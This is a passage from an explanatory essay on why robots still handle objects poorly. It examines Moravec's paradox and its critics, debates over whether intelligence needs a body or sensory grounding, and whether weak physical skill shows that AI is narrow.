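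Letting a person operate the robot is one way to tell whether the hardware or the control policy is at fault. Russ Tedrake told Quanta that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" under human control, and that people who blame it are making excuses. If an operator can do a task, the hardware is good enough, and a better policy could in principle do it too. An operator's failure is harder to interpret, because operators usually get little or no sense of touch from the robot.

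By this test, poor choice of grip, accumulated errors and failure to recover are mostly problems with the model. Much of the trouble with force may also come from the model. Many newer robots can measure the force they exert from the current in their motors, without a separate sensor, but policies would still have to learn to use that measurement. Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, doubts that VLAs can do this and wants to rebuild the models around physical quantities such as force and acceleration.

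A robot's sense of touch depends on both its model and its hardware. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a camera-only policy that learned from a policy with touch sensors. It succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for ordinary camera-only training and 79.5% for its touch-equipped teacher. On four real tasks, the method raised success from 50% to 72.5%. Camera images evidently contain more information about contact than ordinary training extracts, though this won't help much where the camera can't see, such as inside an opaque bag.

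Touch sensors help robots handle objects, but adding them isn't enough either. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a policy without touch averaged 26% on five tasks. Adding touch input raised the average to 42%, and also training the policy to predict upcoming touch raised it to 70%. The method learned from human demonstrations that included touch, so researchers have begun to collect the kind of data Brooks said was missing.

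Timing also depends on both software and hardware. Smaller networks and fast local controllers can shorten the delay before a command, but heavy, stiff fingers still take time to move and can hit an object hard. Fixing heat, worn cables, short battery life and fragile fingers requires better hardware. A better policy might choose movements that strain the motors less, but it can't make a wide gripper fit inside a shirt sleeve.

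## Moravec's paradox and its critics

Missing touch data, worn cables and accumulating errors are specific reasons why robots handle objects badly, but Hans Moravec proposed a much more general one. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility.

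People now use "Moravec's paradox" to refer to an observation about the machines of the 1980s, an evolutionary explanation of that observation, and a forecast about which human skills machines will acquire next. The observation could be right even if the explanation and the forecast are wrong.

### Moravec's observation and explanation

The observation came from robotics laboratories. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), Moravec describes the Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle that computed for about 15 minutes before each metre of travel and took about five hours to cross a large room. Another robot, Shakey, could use a program called STRIPS to work out that it needed a ramp to reach a block on a platform, but its vision software took about an hour to find the block and the ramp in a simple scene.

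Chess showed the same contrast. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) notes that two Carnegie Mellon computers ranked among the world's top 100 players with a person typing in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution, which had refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. Seeing and moving feel easy because large parts of the brain carry them out efficiently and without our awareness. Reasoning feels hard because we are bad at it, but Moravec thought it was "not all that intrinsically difficult".

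In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec estimated how much computing power evolutionarily old skills such as vision require. The retina checks about a million regions of an image for edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each check, or more than a billion instructions a second in total. Moravec scaled this up to the whole brain and got roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. Research robots had stayed at about one million until around 1990.

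Moravec therefore expected robots to catch up as computers improved. In 1991 he predicted that robots would cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients between 2000 and 2010, but Rivière and Denain found no general-purpose robot that had made even a salad by February 2026. He was much closer on hardware. In 2000 he thought affordable computers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power in two or three decades, and a high-end graphics card now performs about 100 trillion operations a second. Too little computing power therefore can't fully explain why robots still drop dishes, though it may explain why the Cart's journey took five hours.

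### Minsky and Pinker

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, made a similar observation but explained it differently. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he describes a robot that he and Seymour Papert built to stack children's blocks. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, and even keeping it from taking blocks out of the tower it was building was difficult. Minsky concludes that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

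Another section, *Uncommon Sense*, attributes the difficulty to the variety of knowledge involved. A program from 1956 solved hard logic problems and one from 1961 solved college-level calculus problems, yet neither contained more than about a hundred facts, most of them similar. A child who builds a house of blocks has to know about shape, space, time, support and balance. Each kind of knowledge needs its own representation and its own skills for using it. This explanation doesn't depend on how long any skill has been evolving.

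The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 1994 that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". From this observation, he predicted that intelligent machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure for decades. After 32 years, his prediction has held for gardeners and cooks.

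### Which skills machines acquired, and when

| Skill | For most people | When machines became good at it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| College-level calculus problems | Hard | 1961 |
| Chess at world-champion level | Hard | 1997 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Easy | From about 2012 |
| Go at world-champion level | Hard | 2016 |
| Understanding speech | Easy | Gradually, from 1990s dictation to spoken conversation in 2024 |
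| Olympiad mathematics | Hard | 2025 |
| Walking and running | Easy | By 2026 on flat ground, but not on every staircase |
| Common sense | Easy | Often good in text by 2026, but unreliable in action |
| Handling household objects | Easy | Not yet |

Calculus, chess and dexterity fit the forecast well, but the skills in the middle of the table don't. If machines acquired skills in the reverse order of human difficulty, they would have mastered Go and olympiad mathematics before object recognition. Instead, object recognition came four years before the Go result and 13 years before the mathematics.

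Locomotion has also improved quickly. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in 2026, faster than the human world record. The fastest robot at the previous year's competition took more than 20 seconds. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says that people, including himself, are bad at judging what is impressive in robotics. Acrobatics that few people can do have proved easier for robots than picking up a Coke can.

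Common sense is harder to classify as easy or difficult for machines. Moravec complained in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, a mistake today's language models are unlikely to make. But in the Butter-Bench tests of October 2025, when the person a robot was looking for had moved, none of the models controlling it noticed and asked where the person was.

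### Narayanan's critique

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejected both the evolutionary explanation and the forecast in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He also argues that nobody has ever tested the general claim. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot the results. The outcome depends heavily on which tasks go into the sample, and he thinks researchers consider only those that interest them:

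| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve tasks like tic-tac-toe every day without anyone paying attention. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks like predicting hit songs because they see no way to make progress. They are interested in soccer because people can play it, which shows that it can be done, and in web search because it is so useful.

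Suppose 100 tasks are divided equally into four groups, according to whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Half of the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines, but so are half of the tasks that are easy for people, so human difficulty doesn't predict machine difficulty. If researchers overlook the tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as tasks involving hit songs, then every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on and has no predictive power. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, made a related point in 1983, five years before *Mind Children*. He called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was easy to automate and recognition hard, and connected the myth to a split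 between researchers who worked on puzzles and proofs and those who worked on patterns.

Narayanan also denies that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Moravec had praised STRIPS, but it planned in a world of a few blocks, using hand-written rules. Such systems break down in open-ended settings, where reasoning takes common sense, which the paradox lists as hard. Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in law or scientific research was still "very much unsolved". Models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out the rules of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3. But those games have fixed rules and clear feedback, the conditions in which he would expect a machine to do well.

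His objection to the evolutionary explanation is more tentative. Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on much older abilities, so there may be no separate skill of "abstract" reasoning for a machine to learn without them. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) similarly suggests that language models may reason unreliably because they lack the simple abilities that children learn first and use to build complex ones.

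Finally, Narayanan thinks the paradox has misled people about the future by encouraging alarm about superhuman reasoning and false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning rapidly improved it around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics processors. A similar jump in robotics could come with as little warning. Narayanan would rather prepare for technology that already exists, because new abilities usually spread slowly. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to replace steam with electricity. But Isola argues that new abilities could spread much faster to robots that are already online.

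### Replies to Narayanan

Moravec's claim was narrower than the version Narayanan attacks. In 1991 he wrote that computers matched people only in "very narrow areas" of rational thought. He counted common sense among the hard problems, and noted that reasoning programs relied on small amounts of clean information prepared by people. In *Ripples and Puddles* he also accepts that human reasoning reuses older abilities. For instance, we recognise written symbols the way our ancestors recognised berries. The criticism about open-ended reasoning therefore applies more to his later readers than to him. But Moravec went beyond his evidence when he called abstract thought intrinsically easy, because the programs he knew had only reasoned about closed problems.

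The selection problem is also less serious for some uses of the paradox. Someone comparing a lawyer's job with a cook's doesn't need to know about tic-tac-toe or undeciphered scripts, which are part of neither job. A fair sample of the tasks people are paid to do could show a reversal even if the set of all possible tasks does not. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) tries to make the idea measurable for the US labour market. It uses the variation in performance between people as a proxy for evolutionary history, because people should differ little in a skill that evolution has perfected. The index also includes how much data exists for a task, how much of the knowledge is tacit, and how efficiently brains learn compared with machines. Combining the four factors may help predict automation, but it doesn't show which of them matters.

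Other defenders argue that human difficulty is a biased measure. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) says that people in general are bad at chess, and that Magnus Carlsen looks brilliant only compared with other people. We find tasks easy if our ancestors needed to do them to survive. This explains why a task that feels hard to us might be easy for a computer, but it gives no reason to expect that. For example, evolution didn't prepare us to predict stock prices, and computers are bad at that too.

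*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) argues that Moravec's observation "holds in a new form": AI systems pass medical licensing exams and write software, but are still weak at physical interaction. The paper attributes this weakness to the need for continuous control with noisy, partial sensor data and no chance to reset, and to training on data that other people collected. The 2026 robot tests support this version of the observation. But the paper's reasons concern the task and the training, so the observation can hold without Moravec's evolutionary explanation.

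### Evolution or data

The rival explanation is that machines first learn tasks with abundant data and easily obtained feedback. Narayanan suggests a version of this for reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and find out at once who won, but nothing can instantly and accurately grade millions of legal arguments. Physical Intelligence applies the idea to robots. It begins with the evolutionary account but then describes the paradox as a problem of sparse data.

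To compare the explanations, it helps to look at skills for which they give different answers:

| | Plentiful data or cheap feedback | Little data, costly feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Evolved long ago** | Recognising objects, running | Handling unfamiliar objects |
| **Recent** | Chess, olympiad mathematics | Open-ended legal argument |

Machines are good at the skills in the left-hand column and much less reliable at those on the right, regardless of when the skills evolved. The comparison between running and handling objects is especially hard to reconcile with the evolutionary explanation. Animals moved around for hundreds of millions of years before primates had hands, so if older skills were harder to reproduce, running should have been harder than handling objects. The data explanation easily accounts for the actual order, because simulators offer cheap and fairly realistic practice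 for running but not for gripping.

A defender of the evolutionary explanation can reply that hands depend on touch, which is far older than primates. Punto Informatico's *I robot umanoidi fanno kung fu, ma non sanno aprire una porta* makes this argument, saying that robots lack something the first multicellular organisms developed half a billion years ago. This helps explain why touch matters, but not why robots could run before they could use their hands well, since running also relies on ancient senses.

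The data explanation has a weakness too, because it is easy to apply after the fact by calling whatever data was available when a method finally worked "plentiful". The web was full of photographs before 2012, but machines couldn't learn much from them until researchers had labelled enough of them and had fast enough processors.

Evolution may also partly explain why the data is missing. People write down how to integrate a function because they had to learn it consciously. Physical Intelligence points out that nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, since everyone can already do it and nobody can put it into words. Similarly, even an expert violin teacher's instructions are only a starting point for practice. On this account, evolution made the skill unconscious, and the lack of written or recorded examples then made it hard for machines.

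### Dexterity as the data grow

If scarce data is the main obstacle, dexterity should improve steadily as companies record more human and robot movement, and robots should need fewer examples to learn each new task. The remaining failures should occur mostly where recordings are still poor, especially those of touch. If the main obstacle is that machines lack what evolution built into the brain, more data should still help, but machines should need far more of it than a child does and continue to struggle with unfamiliar objects.

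The 2026 results so far favour the data explanation. Pretraining on human video substantially improved both GR00T 2 and Figure's Helix 2.5, and GR00T 2 needed only a few demonstrations to learn some new tasks. The companies ran these tests themselves, but such gains would be hard to explain if the gap in physical skill came from something that recordings can't supply.

Comparing the amounts of data gives the evolutionary explanation some support. A three-year-old has been awake for about 13,000 hours. GR00T 2 trained on about 436,000 hours of recordings, more than 30 times as much, yet most three-year-olds are better at picking up an unfamiliar toy. Inherited brain structure could explain the difference, but so could the quality of the child's data. A child feels every object and chooses what to try next, whereas GR00T 2 mostly learned from video of people's hands.

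General-purpose language models complicate both predictions. OpenAI's models improved greatly on the simulated humanoid test between September and November, although they remained weak on tasks involving dishes. Nobody outside the company knows how much robot data the models were trained on. If it was little, better reasoning and coding can substitute for some movement data.

Some people in the industry expect the remaining gap to close quickly. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI can chain them into complex tasks. He expects a robot that can assemble copies of itself in less than two years. He assumes that reliable dexterity is close, which the results with dishes don't yet support. Recording touch on the scale at which companies now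 record video would test the two explanations more directly. If robots trained on those recordings still needed many times a child's experience to handle a new cup, missing touch data would no longer be a good explanation.

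## Whether general intelligence requires a body

Some philosophers and roboticists think physical contact with the world matters for far more than dexterity, and that a system without a body can't be intelligent however well it writes. But "intelligence requires a body" can mean at least four different things:

| Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| A body is part of what thinking is | Something that thinks without a body |
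| Intelligence can't develop without a body | Something that became intelligent without ever having a body |
| Words have meaning only through sensory contact with the world | Something that understands words for things it has never sensed |
| A body helps | Learning that goes just as well without one |

Evidence that a skill can be used without movement doesn't show that it can be learned without movement. For example, an adult who loses all movement may still be able to do mental arithmetic, but may have needed decades of moving around to learn it.

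### A body as part of thinking

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case that general intelligence requires a body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when AI researchers were trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. He argued that everyday skill doesn't consist of rules. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed, but an experienced driver responds directly to the sound of the engine and the shape of the bend. Dreyfus called this kind of direct response skilled coping.

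He also saw a problem with relevance. When a cup tips over, a program that works from facts needs a rule to select the facts that matter, then another rule for when to apply the first, and so on without end. In his view, people avoid this because their bodily needs and habits already make some things in a room stand out.

Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but neural networks learn skills without them, so his objection no longer shows that a machine needs a body. The philosopher Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, suggests that training on text may give language models much of the background Dreyfus had in mind. He adds that researchers can adapt such models to control a body with surprisingly little extra training. The robot results support him more on choosing actions than on carrying them out. RT-2, for instance, used web knowledge to pick the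 right object but learned no new movements from it.

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch go further than Dreyfus. They argue that a creature's senses and actions help determine what world it perceives, a view they call enactive, and they reject the idea that the mind processes a picture of a ready-made world. Colour is their main example. Pigeons have more kinds of colour receptor than people do, so they can distinguish colours that people can't, and neither animal sees the one true set. If perceiving is an activity like this, a system that only receives descriptions of colours doesn't perceive them at all.

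This is plausible for perception, but Chalmers denies that it holds for all thought. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental images. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who described a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought the man would still be aware that he existed. The floating man has eyes he could use, so Chalmers removes the senses altogether. His pure thinker starts with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

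Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a pure thinker, a being that thinks without senses. He concludes that one is possible unless somebody finds a reason why thinking requires senses. He considers several possible reasons and finds good evidence that some thoughts depend on the senses, the body or the surroundings, but not that all thoughts do. A pure thinker couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "dancing", and it wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. But it could think about numbers, causes and its own existence.

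Critics can dispute the step from conceivable to possible, because people can conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. They could also say that the pure thinker only does something that resembles thinking. Chalmers calls this "schminking" and replies that an AI system that schminked would be on a par with a human who thinks. If critics agree that such a system could prove theorems and form scientific hypotheses, the remaining disagreement does not affect what AI can do.

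Today's language models can't disprove the claim that a body is part of thinking, because its defenders can deny that the models think. But if they deny this, the claim no longer predicts that a system without a body will fail at any particular intellectual task.

### Developing intelligence without a body

A thinker without a body could be possible in principle but impossible to produce. Chalmers himself thinks a human born with no working senses would very probably never develop the ability to think.

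Rodney Brooks built a research programme on the idea that intelligence has to start with a body, decades before he criticised plans to train humanoids on video. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that operated in ordinary offices without supervision. Each robot had several layers of control that ran at the same time, with no central planner, and every layer connected perception directly to action. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. The robot relied on what it currently sensed rather than on a stored description of the room.

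Like Moravec, Brooks argued from evolution that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could move and react well. His robots showed that useful behaviour doesn't require a detailed internal model of the world. But building movement before reasoning, as he recommended, turned out to be unnecessary, because language models learned to solve hard mathematical problems without first matching an insect's ability to get around.

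*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposed software environments such as operating systems and databases, where an agent can also perceive, act and be affected by the results, and where experiments cost much less. The computer-use agents in OSWorld 2.0 work in such environments. The reply is compatible with a weaker version of Brooks's view, in which intelligence develops through interaction, whether or not it is physical.

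François Chollet, who later created the ARC tests, argued in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* against the idea that an AI could keep making itself smarter until it far surpassed people. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary: "Intelligence is situational — there is no such thing as general intelligence." Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he says the brain has built-in assumptions about having hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes that follow objects, and that a person needs these assumptions to begin controlling their body. He predicts that a human baby's brain in an octopus's body would probably fail to control it and soon die.

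This thought experiment shows how specialised a brain can be after evolving with one kind of body, but not that every intelligent system must be specialised in the same way. Dream-1 can control robots that it hasn't trained on, and general-purpose language models can operate several kinds of body, though often badly. Chollet's point about culture applies better to language models, whose abilities come mostly from text that people wrote, but a system can depend on a culture without needing a body.

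In a famous 1963 experiment on the body's role in development, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs on a small carousel in a lighted space for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things but only one controlled the movement. The researchers then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a glass surface with a shallow side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so.

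The kittens that rode might just have become timid, so Hein and his colleagues ran another version in 1970. Each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. It later passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, which timidity can't explain.

But other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues gave some kittens something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing on a track. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to see depth without walking, so attention may matter more than self-generated movement.

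These experiments bear on the claim that intelligence can't develop without a body, but they tested only one visual skill in cats. Both kittens had bodies, so even the original result doesn't show what a system without one could learn. At most, it suggests that an animal learns more from what it sees when it chooses its own movements. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 is in a similar position to the passenger kitten because it learns mainly from video of movements it didn't make, but the video still improved its handling of objects.

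People who have never been able to move much provide more direct evidence about thinking. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. In type 1, symptoms usually appear within six months of birth and the child never sits unaided, according to *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*. Clinicians have nevertheless described children with the disease as sharp and observant, and reports often suggest that they have higher cognitive abilities than healthy children their age.

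The evidence is thin and mixed, though. The same paper describes two children with type 1 who had cognitive impairments. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Vaz de Miranda and colleagues, 2019), a review of studies published over three decades, found only nine that met its criteria. The disease might impair cognition by affecting the brain directly, or breathing problems might deprive the brain of oxygen, so the impairments don't show that thinking needs movement.

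If the favourable reports are right, a child can develop normal intelligence without walking, reaching or handling objects. But these children inherit a human brain, they still see, hear, feel and move their eyes, and other people respond to them. Their cases are therefore evidence that intelligence doesn't require physical skill, but they don't show that it can develop without any body at all.

Language models are stronger evidence against that broader claim. They learned mostly from text and images, without a body of their own, and they can now write software, solve olympiad problems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Whether this amounts to general intelligence depends on the definition, but it is much more than Brooks's approach would suggest. The best reply is that the models learned from people who had bodies, so their abilities still depend on bodies. That may be true, but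 it means that a new system can benefit from people's physical experience without having its own.

### Whether words need the senses

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, a question he called the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his main example, in which a system that knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. It can look up any word, but each definition consists of more words it doesn't know.

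Harnad's solution was to connect some basic words to the senses and build the rest from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra looks like a striped horse, and then recognise the first one they see. So even Harnad didn't think people had to sense something before they could talk about it.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other islander, she asks how to build a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller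 argue that the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what "bear" or "stick" refers to. When they gave a request like this to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its replies were useless.

Current models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so Bender and Koller's prediction about performance hasn't held for systems trained on much more text. Their octopus had only two people's messages, while the web contains many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. Current models have usually also trained on images and human feedback, so they aren't a pure test of learning from text. Bender and Koller's argument about meaning could still hold, since a useful answer might have meaning only for the person who reads it.

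Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can escape this problem too. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, and argue that the important one is referential grounding, a connection between an internal state and the thing it is about that depends on the right causal history. For instance, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers. If raters reward the answer that wet cups are slippery, the internal state behind that answer survives training partly because wet cups are slippery. On this account, a model can refer to cups without a camera, and adding a camera doesn't guarantee that it will. They don't claim that the model understands anything.

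Chalmers makes a similar point about names. Most people know Barack Obama only from words and pictures, but they can still think about him because other people's use of the name leads back to him.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People have already connected the words to the world, and the models exploit those connections wherever the text is accurate, consistent and plentiful. On this view, models should do worst on the parts of human experience that people have written little about.

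Studies of blind people test how much language can convey about something a person has never sensed. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people to sort 30 animals by appearance. The two groups sorted the animals similarly by shape (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match) and skin texture (0.77), but much less similarly by colour (0.35).

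Sighted people found colour the easiest of the three to put into words, so it should have been blind people's best result if they mainly memorised descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people instead mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and wings, but colour is much harder to infer this way.

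However, blind people understand how colour works. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports a later study from the same laboratory, in which people born blind understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who lost their sight early also judge red heavier than yellow, but the association is weaker than in sighted people.

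These results are strong evidence that colour words can have meaning for people who have never seen colour. They don't show that language alone is enough, because blind people can still touch and hear, so they have other senses in which to ground their basic words, in Harnad's terms.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with language models, which also lack those other senses. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales, then compared the answers with ratings from several thousand people. For each model and scale, they checked whether the model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other.

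| Kind of scale | Example for "flower" | Model agreed as well as people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No specific sense or movement | How arousing is it? | 16 of 28 comparisons |
| Senses | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | How much do you experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

All six matches in the lower two rows came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people rarely describe movements in text, or because concepts of movement depend more on bodily experience than other concepts do.

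A later experiment suggests that missing data explains much of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. They measured how closely the model's arrangement of words by sensory and motor qualities matched people's. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model still had no body. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

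But a version trained on questions and answers instead of ratings improved much less when it had to give ratings, so the large gains may partly reflect practice at giving ratings. Learning to rate correctly how much people use their hands to experience a cup also doesn't teach a model to pick one up.

Xu and colleagues tested models that are now old, but the differences haven't disappeared. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 newer models list properties of abstract concepts, a standard task in psychology, and found that their answers differed consistently from people's. These studies count against the idea that words mean nothing without the senses, but support Chalmers's narrower view that sensory and bodily concepts are incomplete without the senses.

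### How much a body helps

Yann LeCun's case against relying on text is about the amount of data. In 2024 he estimated that a large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second, which gives

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

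The child has therefore received about 50 times as much data through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that AI won't reach human-level intelligence by training on text.

The result depends on the unit, as it does in Goldberg's comparison of robot data and text, and a count of bytes includes much redundant data. LeCun replies that this redundancy is useful because a network can learn from it by predicting one part of a scene from another. A stronger objection is that children born blind receive almost none of these 10¹⁵ bytes and still learn to speak and reason. LeCun's argument also supports learning from video more than it supports having a body, since a camera can record a kitchen without touching anything in it.

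Chalmers asks whether sensory input makes language models better at text tasks, and finds that the benefit is surprisingly small. GPT-4 scored about the same on law exams and other standardised tests with and without image training. He argues that if somebody spelled out all the information in the images as text, a sufficiently powerful model should do just as well without them. But in practice nobody writes down everything a picture shows, and law exams cover subjects that people already describe thoroughly in words.

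Training on images seems to help models most with concepts that involve sight. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings were better than those of the text-only GPT-3.5 mainly on scales that people associate with vision, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales, but only 26% when they compared Gemini with the text-only PaLM. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so image training may not be the only cause.

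There is less evidence that learning to act improves reasoning. SIMA 2 scored lower in mathematics and science after game training, but this isn't a fair test of whether a body helps, because fine-tuning on one kind of data often weakens other skills. The clearest transfer so far has been from web images and text to robots.

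## Whether weak physical skill shows that AI is narrow

Sceptics can accept that a system without a body might be intelligent and still have an objection. If a model has a working robot arm and keeps dropping the plate, a missing body isn't the problem, and the model seems to lack something that nearly everyone has. Their argument goes like this:

1. A generally intelligent system could do ordinary physical tasks, or learn them about as easily as people do.
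2. Today's AI systems do these tasks badly and learn them slowly.
3. Therefore today's AI systems are narrow, however many subjects they can write about.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If both premises are true, AI isn't fully general, but a system can fall well short of that without being narrow. Someone who speaks nine languages but not Finnish still has a broad knowledge of languages. To conclude that AI is narrow, a sceptic also has to show that the physical failures are evidence about the model's other abilities, for instance that those are also separate skills that don't support each other.

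### What Kelly and LeCun claim

The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both hold views close to this argument, but neither makes quite this argument.

In an essay against the idea of superhuman AI, Kelly (2017) wrote that people don't have general-purpose minds and that AI systems won't either. He bases this on an engineering trade-off rather than on the clumsiness of robots. A device that does many jobs can't do each of them as well as a device built for that job. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

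An early reply, Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, found the essay unconvincing and said that machine intelligence would almost certainly surpass ours eventually. Robot results from 2026 also suggest that the trade-off isn't a reliable rule. In November, two general-purpose language models ranked above every specialised robot model in Playground's index. But the specialised models are far smaller, and one with the same resources might still do better.

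In his recent writing, Kelly shares the sceptics' view that AI lacks physical understanding, but he considers it incomplete rather than narrow. *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), on his blog The Technium, divides human-like intelligence into book knowledge, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning. He thinks language models already greatly exceed people in book knowledge but lack the other two, and he blames the missing "world sense" for the shortage of useful robots. In an October essay on the blog, he called the leading models "by default, generalists", although he still expects thousands of kinds of AI mind, many built for one dull task. He also seems to doubt that physical skill will come quickly. In September he wrote on the blog about a bet with Craig Mod, who felt sure that robots would soon play basketball better than people.

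LeCun goes further and denies that anything is generally intelligent. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument from a December 2025 podcast. He said that people feel general but are highly specialised, and that they are bad at chess because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He also argued that people misjudge which abilities are special, since computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still can't do physically what any cat can.

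LeCun's view therefore gives the sceptics little support. If he is right, no system fits the description in their first premise, and being bad at a large class of tasks is normal for any intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, recommends specialisation. It argues that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, because a system with limited resources will do each task worse if it has to do both.

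Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Much of this dispute comes from the choice of comparison, since people are specialised compared with every computable problem but general compared with the tasks they actually do. The sceptics' argument only makes sense with the second comparison. Hassabis's argument also assumes enough data, so it doesn't help much in robotics, where data is scarce.

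The two men disagree less about AI itself. Fortune (2026) reports that in January, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and that he and LeCun both said large language models weren't the path to it. LeCun was still saying this in September 2026, according to the French publication Alliancy.

### Definitions of general intelligence

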